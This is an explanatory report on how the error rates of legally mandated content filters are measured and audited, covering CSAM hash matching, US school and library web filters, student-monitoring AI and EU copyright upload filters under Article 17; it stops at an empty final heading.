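# Auditing automated enforcement systems that courts and regulators order into use

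## Filters under legal order and how their errors are counted

A mandated filter is an automated system that finds, blocks, removes or corrects content because a law, regulator or court requires it or makes it the practical way to comply. American libraries run web filters as a condition of federal funding, video platforms compare uploads with databases of copyrighted works, and internet providers in Italy and Spain block pirate streams of live sports matches. All these systems sometimes flag lawful or harmless material (a false positive) and sometimes let unlawful material through (a false negative).

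A company that buys a filter for its own purposes has some reason to find out how often it is wrong. A legal requirement weakens that reason, because the company then mainly needs to show that it runs a filter. The authority that imposed the requirement may lack the data to test the filter, and people whose lawful posts are removed see only their own cases. Who checks the error rate therefore depends a good deal on how the law led the company to use the filter, and on which of several different numbers "error rate" means.

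### Four kinds of legal pressure

A court or regulator can directly order a named company to block a site, remove copies of a post or change an algorithm. The company is then before the authority, which can ask for evidence of accuracy if it thinks to.

A statutory duty covers a whole class of companies or institutions. The US Children's Internet Protection Act of 2000 (CIPA) imposes a weaker requirement. According to *Calculating Error Rates For Filtering Software* (Resnick, Hansen and Richardson, 2004), Congress made filtering software a condition of some federal funding for schools and libraries. An institution can therefore refuse to use the software if it gives up that funding.

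Liability law can lead platforms to filter uploads even if it never mentions filters. If a platform is liable for what its users upload unless it took adequate steps, and users upload millions of files a day, only software can take those steps. European copyright law comes close to this. Such liability can encourage platforms to remove lawful files, because they are liable for unlawful files they miss but seldom for lawful ones they remove. In *The impact of algorithms for online content filtering or moderation*, a study for the European Parliament, Sartor and Loreggia (2020) warned that badly designed regulation can lead to too much filtering as well as too little.

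The mildest form of legal order is a permission with conditions. EU Regulation 2021/1232 suspended parts of the privacy rules for electronic communications so that messaging and webmail services could choose to keep scanning for child sexual abuse material (CSAM). According to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025), providers had to limit errors "to the maximum extent possible", maintain human oversight, handle complaints and publish yearly figures. After the permission expired, Tar (2026) reported in April, in *Platforms face EU legal ‘gray zone’ to continue scanning*, that companies still scanning faced a growing risk of legal challenge. In June, governments were working on an extension (Council of the EU, *Proposal for a Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1232*, 2026).

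### How the filters work and where they fail

The simplest technique is the blocklist, a list of forbidden web addresses or expressions. The software checks the address a user requests, or the words a user posts, against the list and blocks any match. Because an address list doesn't reflect what is on a page today, a site that has changed hands stays blocked until somebody edits the list, and a new one stays open until somebody adds it. Word lists fail even more easily, because a misspelling or an emoji is enough to get past them. Accuracy also depends on the settings. Resnick and colleagues report an informal survey of 20 school systems and libraries, none of which used the vendor's default settings, so an accuracy figure for the default would not have applied to any of them.

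Hash matching software runs each known unlawful file through a mathematical function that returns a short fingerprint, called a hash, and stores these hashes in a reference list. It then hashes every new upload and looks for the result on the list. With an exact hash, two different files practically never share a fingerprint, so the matching step produces almost no false positives. But it produces false negatives very easily, because compressing a file or cutting a second from a song gives the copy an entirely different hash.

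A perceptual hash gives similar pictures similar fingerprints. It turns an image into a row of numbers, and the software measures the distance between that row and the rows on the list. Any distance below a chosen threshold counts as a match, so resized or lightly edited copies also match. *Phaser perceptual hashing algorithms evaluation and results* describes how a loose threshold matches unrelated pictures and a strict one misses real copies. The operator picks the threshold, so a perceptual hash has no error rate independent of that setting.

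Before training its AI models, Amazon scanned billions of items from the public web for known CSAM. It deliberately used an "over-inclusive threshold", according to a spokesperson quoted in The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026). In 2025 the scan flagged 1,098,047 images and videos. Amazon reported all of them to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes companies' CSAM reports to police. Human reviewers later confirmed 4,376 of them, according to Amazon's transparency report for that year. The other 99.60% were false positives, and Amazon withdrew those reports.

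Hash matching finds only material that someone has already identified, so companies use classifiers for new material. People label a large set of examples by whether they belong to a category, training adjusts the model to match those labels, and the model then scores new items. The operator again sets a threshold above which the system flags an item. Classifiers do badly on kinds of content that were rare in their training examples and on content whose meaning depends on context. Sartor and Loreggia give two examples. Neither software nor moderators stopped the video of the Christchurch mosque shootings in March 2019 before it was online, while YouTube removed thousands of videos of atrocities in Syria that could have served as evidence of war crimes. The footage looked similar but had opposite purposes. Classifiers have improved greatly since, but they still learn from human labels, and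 those labels are also the ground truth against which their output is scored. A reviewer's bias can therefore affect both the model and its test results.

The reference list can also contain errors. If a harmless picture gets onto it, the filter will wrongly flag every copy, and changing the threshold won't fix that. NCMEC hired Concentrix, a content-moderation contractor, to look for such entries. Concentrix (2024) had two moderators independently compare each of 538,922 images and videos on NCMEC's list with the definition in US federal law. They found 59 exceptions, about one in 9,100. Fifty did not meet the definition, five were cartoons or anime, two videos would not play, and in two cases the moderators could not tell whether the person was a child. NCMEC removed all 59 within five business days.

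That list has very few errors, but Concentrix audited only that one list, at one date, and companies also match against others. The Tech Coalition's *Understanding CSAM detection*, a guide from the industry's child-safety association, explains that company databases can include material that platforms identified themselves, as well as entries from hotlines and child protection organisations. Concentrix did not examine those entries or the matching software that uses the list.

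### False positive rate, precision and base rate

Every item that a filter examines ends up in one of four groups. True positives (TP) are unlawful and flagged, false positives (FP) are harmless and flagged, true negatives (TN) are harmless and left alone, and false negatives (FN) are unlawful and missed. The usual measures are fractions of these counts:

- False positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of all harmless items that the system wrongly flags.
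- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of flagged items that are in fact unlawful.
- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of unlawful items that the system catches.
- Base rate = (TP + FN) / (TP + FP + TN + FN), the share of all items examined that are unlawful.

The false positive rate matters to an ordinary user who wants to know how likely the filter is to hit a harmless post. Precision matters to a police officer who has a report on the desk and wants to know how likely it is to be right. People often quote one as if it were the other, though the base rate stands between them:

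precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

Resnick and colleagues show the effect with a hypothetical filter that misclassifies 1% of forbidden sites and 1% of acceptable ones. In one test set, 1% of the sites it blocks are acceptable. In another test set, with a much higher concentration of acceptable sites, 50% of the sites blocked by the same filter are acceptable.

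The unlawful share of content in messaging services is far smaller than in any such test. Microsoft scanned over 9.6 billion content items worldwide in 2024, according to its *CY2024 EU CSAM Interim Regulatory Report*, and the Commission reports that Microsoft identified over 26,000 of them, or 0.00027%, as CSAM. The table shows how many false flags different false positive rates would have added if all 26,000 identifications were correct and practically everything else was harmless.

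| Assumed false positive rate | False flags among 9.6 billion items | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 billion | about 0.2 | above 99.99% |
| 1 in a million | 9,600 | about 73% |
| 0.1% (1 in 1,000) | 9.6 million | about 0.27% |

At this base rate, a filter that is right about 99.9% of harmless items would still be wrong in more than 99 of every 100 flags it raised. Plain accuracy, the share of all items that a system gets right, is even less informative here, because a filter that flagged nothing would score better than 99.999%.

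None of the three rows is a measurement of Microsoft's system, and Microsoft told the Commission that it had too little data to calculate an error rate. The first row uses a widely cited figure for PhotoDNA, Microsoft's perceptual hash and the most widely used tool for detecting known CSAM. The Commission repeats the figure as an estimate "on the basis of testing", citing congressional testimony by Hany Farid, who developed PhotoDNA with Microsoft researchers. Farid (2019), in *Fostering a Healthier Internet to Protect Consumers*, gives an "expected error rate of approximately 1 in 50 billion" in one sentence, to contrast PhotoDNA with a Facebook classifier that told broccoli from marijuana 91% of the time. He describes no test. It is unclear whether the rate applies to each image or to each comparison between an image and one entry on the list. If it applies to comparisons, checking against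 the 213,037 images on NCMEC's list in 2023 would falsely flag roughly one image in 235,000, or about 41,000 in the year covered by Microsoft's data if every item was an image.

Other published figures are no better supported. In *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA*, Steinebach (2024) notes that users of the tool carried out most of the evaluations and did not publish them. He also advises caution about a claimed error rate below one in a trillion, which may not rest on measurement alone. PhotoDNA may well be extremely precise, but outsiders cannot confirm that from these figures.

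The 0.1% in the last row also comes from the Commission's report, where it rests on a mistake. The Commission writes that Thorn, a non-profit that makes detection software, can set its classifier to 99% precision, "meaning a 0.1% false positive rate". But a false positive rate can't be calculated from precision without knowing what share of items are CSAM. The two figures are consistent only if at least about one item in eleven is CSAM, which might be true of a test set but is far from true of people's messages. To reach 99% precision in Microsoft's traffic, with 26,000 correct flags, a filter could wrongly flag at most about one harmless item in 37 million.

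Amazon's scan shows the same gap in practice. Its precision was 0.4%, but if "billions" of scanned items means at least two billion, it wrongly flagged fewer than one harmless item in 1,800, and a company could truthfully publish either number.

### Three ways to measure the errors

The easiest method is to count successful appeals. Sartor and Loreggia cite YouTube's figures for the first quarter of 2020, when the company removed 6,111,008 videos, users appealed against 165,941 removals, and reviewers reinstated 41,059 videos. The error rate is 0.7% as a share of all removals, or 25% as a share of appeals. The true rate for all removals could be between these figures or outside them, because people who appeal are not a random sample of those affected. Some people don't appeal because they never notice the removal, give up, or know that it was right. There may also be nobody to appeal. Amazon's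 million false flags concerned files collected from the web, so an appeals count would have shown no errors. Counting appeals also misses material that a filter should have removed but didn't.

Human review of flagged items is better, and it measures precision directly if the reviewers are reliable. It cannot give the false positive rate, because nobody has counted the harmless items that the filter left alone. Resnick and colleagues illustrate this with evidence from the litigation over library filters. Benjamin Edelman tested more than 500,000 web addresses and collected 6,777 that filters blocked. About two-thirds of those were later classified as wrongly blocked, but if most of the unblocked addresses were acceptable, the filters may have blocked under 1% of acceptable sites. Reviewing flagged items also does not find the harmful items that the filter missed. Messaging providers that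 reported to the Commission based some of their CSAM error ratios on appeals and others on human review, so the ratios are not comparable.

Finding false negatives requires a random sample of everything the filter examined, including items it did not flag. People judge each sampled item without regard to the filter's decision. Comparing their judgments with the filter's decisions shows its errors. Hotmail, Microsoft's email service, did this for spam. *How to measure False Positive rates*, a post by a member of Microsoft's spam-filtering team, describes graders who occasionally received a copy of a message from their own mail and marked it as spam or not. The same sample gives the false positive rate, precision and recall.

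Measuring rare errors by sampling requires very large samples. Microsoft's *Why you need large data sets to measure yourself effectively* gives the example of a filter that wrongly catches one message in 2,500. A tester who looks at 2,500 messages has a 36.8% chance of seeing no errors, and might report that the filter is perfect. As a rule of thumb, a test that finds no errors in n items supports, with 95% confidence, only the claim that the true rate is below 3/n. To support a rate of one in 50 billion by sampling alone, a tester would need about 150 billion harmless items with no false matches. False negatives are as hard to find. Even if Microsoft's filters had missed as many CSAM items as they found in 2024, a random sample of a million items would contain on average fewer than three of the missed ones. Testers can sample more heavily where they expect errors, for instance just below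 the threshold, and correct for it afterwards. Sampling private messages has a further drawback, since people would have to read mail that no system had flagged.

### Changes after the filter goes live

Each of these figures measures a system at one moment. Drift is a change in the error rate after deployment, caused by changes in the content, the reference list or the software. Resnick and colleagues had to allow for drift in 2004 because vendors updated their blocklists so regularly that a fair comparison required testers to update every product and run all the tests at nearly the same time.

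The chat platform Discord checks uploads for similarity to known harmful material. The check wrongly matched pictures of square grids, including chessboards and inventory screens from the game Minecraft (Dellinger 2026, *Discord Goes Ban-Happy, Suspends People for Benign Images*). Discord meant to pause a user's uploads while a human reviewed the picture, but a bug banned the account instead and kept the ban in place afterwards. According to Windows Central's *We've unbanned everyone affected by this bug*, this affected about 8,200 accounts from May 2026 on, and 200 more in a single weekend in July, before the company publicly explained the problem after a user complained on social media. A test of the matching software alone would have missed the bug that caused the bans, because it acted after the match.

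Scope creep is the extension of a system to content, services or purposes beyond those for which it was first ordered. Hash matching is easy to extend in this way because the software works the same way whatever the list contains. Technology companies already share a database of hashes of terrorist videos, and *Outside Looking In* (2022) describes a proposal to search for misinformation on WhatsApp with perceptual hashes on users' own devices. A system can also be extended covertly. *Deep perceptual hashing algorithms with hidden dual purpose* (2023) concerns a hash function that detects copies of known images and also secretly performs facial recognition. *Re-purposing Perceptual Hashing based Client Side Scanning for Physical Surveillance* (2022) examines a similar threat.

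Farid finds the slippery-slope argument hard to take seriously, since societies limit speech offline without the predicted consequences. This is a fair reply to the claim that filters will inevitably be extended to other material. It is a weaker reply to the claim that extending them is easy, and Farid himself proposed in testimony scanning on users' devices for known CSAM "and other harmful material". Auditors cannot detect such an extension from error rates, because a filter that finds exactly what is on its list has perfect precision by its own standard, even if somebody added items that the legal order does not cover. To check a filter's scope, they have to compare its list with the order.

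Transparency reports are one of three kinds of oversight that produce the figures the public sees. In them, an operator periodically publishes figures about its own system, and some laws, such as the EU's Digital Services Act, require platforms to include accuracy. Amazon's account of its 99.60% figure is a candid example, but Amazon chose the threshold, employed the reviewers and did the counting. In a letter to US Senator Charles Grassley, Amazon (2026) added that new filtering had "substantially" reduced the false positive rate, but it did not give the new rate.

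An audit is an examination of a system or its figures, against stated criteria, by someone other than the operator. Concentrix's review of the hash list was an audit against the federal definition, although NCMEC commissioned it and set its terms. Accreditation is approval of a technology against a set standard before anyone is ordered to use it, and it can keep a poor tool from becoming compulsory. But the accreditation test uses a chosen set of items at a chosen threshold. An operator that later changes the threshold, or runs the tool on traffic with a different base rate, can get a very different precision from the same software.

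## Web filters in American schools and libraries

To receive either of two federal subsidies, schools and libraries must certify under the Children's Internet Protection Act (CIPA) that they run a "technology protection measure", in practice a web filter, on their computers. The first subsidy, E-rate, takes 20% to 90% off the cost of internet access and network equipment. The second is a set of grants to libraries under the Library Services and Technology Act.

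The filter has to guard against obscene images, child pornography and, while a minor is using the computer, images "harmful to minors". The Act limits that last category to sexual images that appeal to a prurient interest, are patently offensive by the standard of what is suitable for minors, and have no serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value for minors. The Act does not require anyone to block text.

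*Ensuring Children’s Safe Use of Screens and E-Rate-Funded Services* (2026), a Federal Communications Commission (FCC) notice about possible new rules, lists what applicants to the agency's E-rate program must certify. They must adopt an internet safety policy after public notice and a hearing, and keep the filter running whenever anyone uses the computers. Schools must also monitor what minors do online and teach them how to behave there. Nothing on the list concerns the filter's accuracy, and nobody has to test the filter before or after buying it.

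School boards and libraries decide what other material is inappropriate for minors, and the Act bars federal agencies from reviewing those decisions. The FCC can refuse money to a district that fails to filter out pornography. But the law sets no consequence for filtering too much, according to *Schools Were Just Supposed To Block Porn* (2024), an investigation by The Markup, a technology news outlet.

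### The error rates in the library case

The closest thing to an audit came from a lawsuit. Libraries, their patrons and web publishers argued that the Act would make public libraries violate their patrons' right to free speech. They did not challenge the rules for schools. Three federal judges heard eight days of testimony from 20 witnesses, mostly about how well filters worked. Their opinion in *American Library Association v. United States*, Becker (2002), goes through each expert's method.

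One expert on each side tested lists of sites gathered largely through keyword searches. The court gave both studies little weight because the lists were neither random nor typical of what library patrons visit. *Calculating Error Rates For Filtering Software* makes the more basic objection that both experts drew separate samples of acceptable and forbidden sites, which made the base rate of forbidden sites arbitrary and therefore also the share of blocks that were wrong.

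Library logs gave better evidence. Cory Finnell, a consultant for the government who had built a reporting tool for the filter company N2H2, examined the sites that filters had blocked in three public libraries. He and three helpers checked whether each site fitted the vendor's own category. David Biek, head librarian at Tacoma's main library, did the same with a random sample of blocks from his own system. The plaintiffs relied on Edelman's list of 6,777 blocked addresses. To compile it, he tested many addresses from directory categories unrelated to sex, such as government. Joseph Janes, who taught library science, then had reviewers judge a random sample of the list by whether a librarian would refer a patron to each site.

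| Study | Blocked items judged | Standard | Share judged wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finnell, Tacoma (Cyber Patrol) | 836 | Vendor's category | 6.3% |
| Finnell, Westerville (Websense) | 185 | Vendor's category | 14.6% |
| Finnell, Greenville (N2H2) | 1,607 | Vendor's category | 5.4% |
| Biek, Tacoma (Cyber Patrol) | 786 | Vendor's category | 2% |
| Biek, Tacoma (Cyber Patrol) | 786 | Library's own policy | 4% |
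| Edelman and Janes (four filters) | 699 | Useful in a library | 67.8% |

Most of the gap between 2% and 68% comes from the choice of sites. Edelman looked for errors among sites with hardly any pornography, so almost any block he found was likely to be wrong. Finnell's logs had the opposite bias, because they recorded what patrons tried to open while they knew a filter was running, and some patrons probably avoided borderline sites.

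The court treated Finnell's rates as minimums for other reasons too. He counted repeated attempts to reach one site as a single block. He also used the vendors' categories, which are far broader than the Act's. A filter that blocks an ordinary nude photograph under "nudity" is correct by the vendor's definition, but the Act does not cover that photograph for adult users. Neither Finnell nor Biek kept copies of the pages, so nobody could recheck their judgments or explain why they got 6% and 2% for the same product in the same library system.

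Finnell also estimated how much the filters missed. Of 159 sites that Westerville's filter had let through, he judged that it should have blocked one, or 0.6%. The court rejected this figure because of its denominator. In the court's example, patrons visit 1,010 sites, ten of them pornographic, and the filter misses two. Finnell's method divides two by all the unblocked sites and gets 0.2%, while the usual method divides two by the ten pornographic sites and gets 20%.

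The same choice arises for wrongly blocked sites. *Study of Average Error Rates for Censorware Programs*, by the anti-filtering group Peacefire, gave the filter SurfWatch an error rate of 82%, because 42 of the 51 sites it blocked were not pornographic. But Peacefire had tested 1,000 domains, so if nearly all the others were harmless, SurfWatch wrongly blocked only about 4% of acceptable sites. Resnick and colleagues suggest that each figure could suit a different legal test. Under strict scrutiny, which requires a restriction to be narrowly tailored, a court might ask what share of the blocks are wrong. Under a looser test of reasonableness, it might ask how much acceptable material the filter blocks.

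Edelman published his list in October 2001 and retested the addresses early in 2002. Cyber Patrol still blocked only 7% of those it had blocked before, while N2H2 still blocked 55% and Websense 76%. Edelman's records showed that an employee of Cyber Patrol's maker had visited the list. Most vendors had no schedule for rechecking sites they had already categorised, so Cyber Patrol's large correction came about because a litigant had done the checking for its maker.

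In May 2002 the court struck down the library provisions. It applied strict scrutiny and found that nobody could then build a filter that avoided both substantial overblocking and underblocking. The programs that gathered pages for review could search text but not images, although the Act concerns images. Vendors did not train their reviewers in the legal definitions, and they kept their lists secret, so libraries did not really know what they were blocking.

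The Supreme Court reversed the decision in 2003, by six votes to three, without finding that filters were more accurate than the trial court had thought. Four of the six justices in the majority held that a library offering internet access is choosing material for its patrons, much as it chooses books, and that strict scrutiny therefore did not apply. They were not very concerned about wrongly blocked sites, because an adult could ask a librarian to unblock a site or switch off the filter. The other two also relied on this. The ACLU, a civil liberties group that represented some of the plaintiffs, wrote in *Supreme Court Rules on Web Blocking Case* that adults "can insist that the software be disabled".

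The Court upheld the law because users could get errors corrected, which made the number of errors less important. That reasoning is defensible if unblocking is quick and people are willing to ask. But libraries do not have to certify how fast they unblock sites or how often they refuse, and the trial judges had doubted that patrons would ask a librarian to unblock a page about a sensitive subject. The Court's reasoning also concerned adults, while most people subject to school filters are children.

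### The Kaiser test and the cost of stricter settings

In 2002 the *Journal of the American Medical Association* published a test that the Kaiser Family Foundation, a health policy organisation, had funded. The researchers, who included Resnick, entered search terms on 24 health topics into six search engines and collected the first 40 results of each search. They ran these sites, and a set of pornographic ones, through filters at different settings. The averages were:

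| Setting | Health sites blocked | Pornographic sites blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Least restrictive | 1.4% | 87% |
| Intermediate | 5% | 90% |
| Most restrictive | 24% | 91% |

At their strictest setting, the filters blocked four more pornographic sites per hundred than at their loosest, and about 23 more health sites per hundred. These figures are averages, and error rates for searches on "condom" and "gay" were quite different from those for "depression" and "breast cancer", so a pupil's chance of being wrongly blocked depended on the subject of the search.

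Resnick and colleagues recall that few people disputed these findings, and that supporters and opponents of filters both said the results proved them right. They attribute this to values, since people differ in how they weigh a missed pornographic site against a blocked health page. Still, given this table, it is hard to see why anyone would choose the strictest setting unless they wanted to block more than pornography, as many schools did.

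### What schools chose to block

Students in Missouri's Rockwood School District who open a blocked page see a message that the site does not comply with the filtering requirements of CIPA "or Rockwood School District", so they cannot tell from it which applies. The Markup found students who had seen this message while looking for an analysis of the *Odyssey* and for pictures of eyes for an art project.

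The Markup asked 26 school districts for their web filter logs. Sixteen supplied records, which contained over 1.9 billion blocks in about a month. Thirteen of these districts gave the categories of the blocked sites. Games and social media were among the most frequent, and pornography and nudity were not in any district's top ten. Eight districts blocked sites labelled "sex education" or "abortion". The Rockwood district in Missouri blocked almost 50 sites under the label "human sexuality", none of which hosted pornographic images. Younger pupils there could not open the site of the Trevor Project, which offers suicide prevention for LGBTQ+ young people, but they could open sites opposed to LGBTQ+ rights. A court had ruled against another Missouri district for doing the same more than a decade earlier. Rockwood's chief information officer, Bob Deneau, said he had not heard of the case.

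The 1.9 billion figure is not a count of errors. According to The Markup's *How We Investigated Web Censorship in Schools* (2024), the logs mixed pupils with staff and guests, who often had stricter settings, and the reporters started with the districts that banned the most books. The figure includes advertisements and other parts of pages. Pornography may rank low partly because few pupils look for it at school.

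The records are much better evidence of scope creep. Classifying the Trevor Project under "human sexuality" is correct by the filter vendor's definition. The district chose to block that category, though the Act did not require it to. The Act also does not require schools to block social media, as the FCC stated in 2011, but 12 districts blocked sites in those categories.

Deneau said his department asks whether a category has an educational purpose before unblocking it. Scott Hansen, chief technology officer in Manatee County, Florida, said the most widely used filters now categorise sites well and few teachers ask for changes. Hansen and Rockwood's staff also said some of the blocks on legitimate sites affected only guests. Securly's "sexual content" category covers sexual health and LGBTQ+ advocacy. The vendor said the category helps schools avoid overblocking because they can allow such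 sites for suitable age groups. Impero, which makes Rockwood's filter, did not respond.

A low number of complaints is weak evidence that a filter is accurate when pupils have no way to complain. Only three of the 16 districts let pupils ask directly for a site to be unblocked, and three more let them ask through a teacher. In a survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, 57% of teachers said filters made it hard for pupils to complete assignments. CalMatters (2025) later put the figure at about 70% for both teachers and pupils.

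### AI that watches pupils' accounts

Many schools have gone from blocking pages to reading what pupils write. Products such as Gaggle and Lightspeed Alert scan school accounts and devices for signs of violence or self-harm and alert staff, and sometimes the police. *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* (O'Daffer and Bloss, 2025) examined the websites of 14 companies in this market. Ten said they used AI to flag activity, but only six mentioned a team of people who review the flags. Twelve monitored pupils around the clock.

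Vendors rarely publish false alarm rates. *Schools are using AI to spy on students*, an Associated Press investigation (Lurye, 2025), used a public records request to obtain figures for Lawrence, Kansas. Gaggle alerted the district to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be nonissues, which puts precision at a little over one in three. Over 200 of the false alarms came from homework. The false positive rate may still be tiny, since pupils write a great deal, but the figures do not include the number of items scanned. They also leave out the threats that Gaggle missed.

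Some errors had consequences before anyone corrected them. Gaggle wrongly flagged pictures from a photography class as nudity and deleted them from the pupils' accounts. The pupils could show the mistake only because they had kept copies elsewhere. The district later adjusted the settings to reduce false alerts. In Tennessee, police arrested a 13-year-old girl over an offensive joke in a school chat that Gaggle had flagged. State law requires schools to report any threat of mass violence immediately, so a flag can reach the police before anyone has considered the context.

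Alert counts from different districts are hard to compare. In Vancouver, Washington, Gaggle generated alerts on nearly 2,200 pupils, about 10% of enrolment, within a year, according to *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence*. In Polk County, Florida, which has more than 100,000 pupils, the school safety programme received nearly 500 alerts in four years, and 72 involuntary hospitalisations followed. Pupils in the two places are unlikely to differ that much, so the districts probably used different settings or counted alerts at different stages.

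Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, said the Tennessee school had not used the product as intended, which is to find early warning signs before a problem becomes a police matter. Lightspeed said its software helps understaffed schools to be "proactive rather than punitive". Officials in Lawrence said the technology had detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence, and a counsellor in Vancouver valued even minor alerts as a chance to meet pupils she did not know. If the Lawrence figure is right, many parents would accept having a lot of homework flagged by mistake. But the figure does not show how many of those pupils would have come to an adult's attention anyway, and O'Daffer and Bloss found little research on whether the monitoring works. The Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school district sued in federal court* reported that students have sued over what they call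 unconstitutional surveillance, and that the district's leaders declined to discuss the case with the paper.

It is unclear how much of this monitoring the Act requires. Schools must monitor "the online activities of minors", but the Center for Democracy and Technology asked the FCC to clarify the phrase in 2022, and the FCC was still inviting comments on its meaning in a June 2026 notice. In the same notice, the FCC asks whether filtering should cover every device on a school's network, including pupils' own, and whether it should revisit its 2011 position on social media. It also raises the possibility of making screen time limits a condition of E-rate money. Meltzer (2026) reports in *Trump’s support for AI in schools could be undercut* that by September the FCC was considering whether to end the subsidy.

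## Copyright matching under European law

Unlike the American law on school filters, European copyright law prohibits upload platforms from blocking lawful files in their efforts to keep out infringing ones. In principle, this gives an auditor a definite rule to test against.

The largest system to test is Content ID, YouTube's copyright matcher. YouTube launched it in 2007, the year the media company Viacom sued for $1 billion over users' uploads. Content ID is older than the EU rules, but platforms now need something like it to comply with them. *Platform Governance and Automated Enforcement* (Arnórsson, Bechtold and colleagues, 2026) reports that systems at Meta and TikTok follow a similar design.

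### From reference file to appeal

A rightholder, such as a record label or film studio, gives YouTube a reference file, which is a recording of the work. The rightholder also states which rights it holds and in which countries, and chooses whether to block matching videos, collect the advertising revenue from them or only track their views.

YouTube's software turns each reference file into a fingerprint that can still match copies with small changes, as a perceptual hash does for images, and compares every upload with these fingerprints. For music, it first checks for the same recording and, if there is no match, for the same melody, which can identify a cover version. When the software finds a match, it creates a claim and applies the action the rightholder chose, without human review of the video.

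| Step | Who decides | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Reference file | Rightholder | States its rights, the countries and the action to take |
| Claim | YouTube's software | Applies that action to matching uploads |
| Dispute by the uploader | Rightholder | Has 30 days to uphold or release the claim, which lapses if it does not answer |
| Appeal by the uploader | Rightholder | Has 7 days to give way or file a formal removal request |
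| Removal request | YouTube | If the request is valid, removes the video and gives the channel a copyright strike |
| Counter-notice by the uploader | Rightholder, then a court | YouTube restores the video, and the rightholder has to sue to pursue the matter |

The rightholder rules twice on objections to its own claim, and nobody independent considers the merits unless the case reaches court. Uploaders who keep disputing claims also risk losing their channel, which can happen after three strikes.

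YouTube's main safeguard is restricting who may use Content ID, because it checks little of what rightholders enter. In its first transparency report, YouTube (2021) warned that careless use of the system could harm other rightholders and lawful expression. The database does not require a copyright's expiry date, so claims can drift into error without any change in the software. A claim that is correct in December can become wrong in January, when a composer's works enter the public domain, and it will stay wrong until the rightholder updates the entry or an uploader objects.

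### What Article 17 requires

Article 17 of the EU's 2019 directive on copyright in the digital single market covers services that store large amounts of copyrighted material uploaded by users and organise and promote it for profit. These services are responsible for their users' uploads and need the rightholders' permission. According to the European Commission's *Assessment of the impact of Article 17(6) of Directive (EU) 2019/790* (2024), a service without permission can avoid liability only if it shows that it made best efforts to get permission and made best efforts to keep specific works unavailable once rightholders had supplied the necessary information. It must also act quickly on notices and make best efforts to stop the same works from being uploaded again.

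Whether a service has made best efforts depends on its size and audience and on the cost of the available tools. Services less than three years old with a turnover under €10 million do not have to block works in advance, but they must still act on notices.

Under paragraph 7 of the Article, however, cooperation between platforms and rightholders must not make lawful uploads unavailable, and users must be able to rely on the exceptions for quotation, criticism, review, caricature, parody and pastiche. Paragraph 8 rules out a general duty to monitor. Under paragraph 9, platforms must offer a fast and effective complaint procedure in which rightholders justify their requests and a human reviews any decision to block. Users must also be able to take disputes to an out-of-court body or a judge.

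These duties are hard to meet with the available software. COMMUNIA's *The Post-DSM Copyright Report* (2024) says that matching tools identify content well but cannot assess the context in which someone uses it. Twenty seconds of a film have the same fingerprint in a critic's review as in a pirate's upload. COMMUNIA campaigns for wider user rights, but the limitation it describes follows from how fingerprinting works.

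### The Court of Justice's condition

Poland asked the EU's Court of Justice to annul the duties in Article 17 to keep works unavailable and to stop them from coming back. It argued that platforms could fulfil these duties only by automatically checking every upload before publication, which would violate freedom of expression. In *Poland v European Parliament and Council* (2022), case C-401/19, the Court accepted that the duties required such checks. *What does the CJEU judgment in the Polish challenge to Article 17* (2022), on the copyright blog IPKat, notes the Court's remark that no valid alternative to automatic recognition tools appeared to exist. Article 17 therefore restricts freedom of expression, and the Court had to decide whether the restriction was justified.

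The Court of Justice held that the directive contains enough safeguards to be compatible with freedom of expression. Platforms need only make their best efforts to block infringing works, but they must actually keep lawful uploads available, so their efforts against infringement do not excuse the loss of lawful uploads. A filter that might not distinguish adequately between lawful and unlawful content would be incompatible with freedom of expression. Platforms also cannot be required to block an upload if they would have to make their own independent legal assessment to establish that it was unlawful. The complaint procedure is an additional protection, so a platform may not block first and rely on complaints to correct its mistakes.

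The Court did not say how accurate "adequately" is, or which measure of accuracy counts. Suppose that 1,000 uploads contain a known song and 50 of them are lawful parodies or quotations. If a matcher blocks all 1,000, it blocks all 50 lawful uploads, which are the ones the Court wanted to protect. Its precision is still 95%, and its false positive rate among all lawful uploads may be tiny, since most of them do not contain the song. A sensible test would therefore use only lawful uploads that contain somebody else's work.

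Neither the directive nor the judgment assigned any EU body to run such a test. France is a partial exception at national level because its media regulator, Arcom, is tasked with evaluating platforms' protection measures. The accuracy figures that platforms publish under the Digital Services Act do not have to address this legal distinction separately.

### Germany's rule on minor uses

Germany tried to define the legal distinction in terms that software can measure. Its 2021 act on platforms' copyright liability presumes that an upload is lawful if it contains less than half of another person's work (though pictures may appear whole), combines that work with other content, and either makes only minor use of the work or carries the uploader's declaration that the law permits the use.

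A use is minor if it involves no more than 15 seconds of film or sound, 160 characters of text or 125 kilobytes of an image, and earns no significant income. If the filter would block something longer, the platform must tell the uploader and let them make the declaration. Uploads presumed lawful stay online while the platform deals with any complaint from the rightholder, which it must do within a week. A trusted rightholder can have an upload blocked immediately if a person has checked it and the use would seriously harm the work's commercial exploitation.

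A regulator could audit compliance quite cheaply, for instance by uploading 14-second clips with commentary and counting how many the filter blocks. But this would only measure compliance with the presumption. The presumption is sometimes wrong, because a ten-second clip can infringe copyright and a three-minute parody can be lawful. Under the German rule, some infringing material will stay up for a few days so that lawful material does not disappear in the meantime. That delay harms rightholders, which is why they resisted rules of this kind.

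Few countries have followed. *The Post-DSM Copyright Report* (Nobre, 2026), which compared national laws for COMMUNIA, found that most member states merely repeat the directive's statement that platforms must not block lawful uploads. The comparison relied partly on machine translation, and national experts did not check it systematically. *Consultation Feedback on CDSM* (2026), from the European Pirates, a political party, says that Germany and Austria give uploads real protection before they are blocked. It also says that Spain and Italy require disputed uploads to stay down until the dispute is resolved, which is hard to reconcile with the Court's reasoning.

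### What YouTube's dispute figures imply

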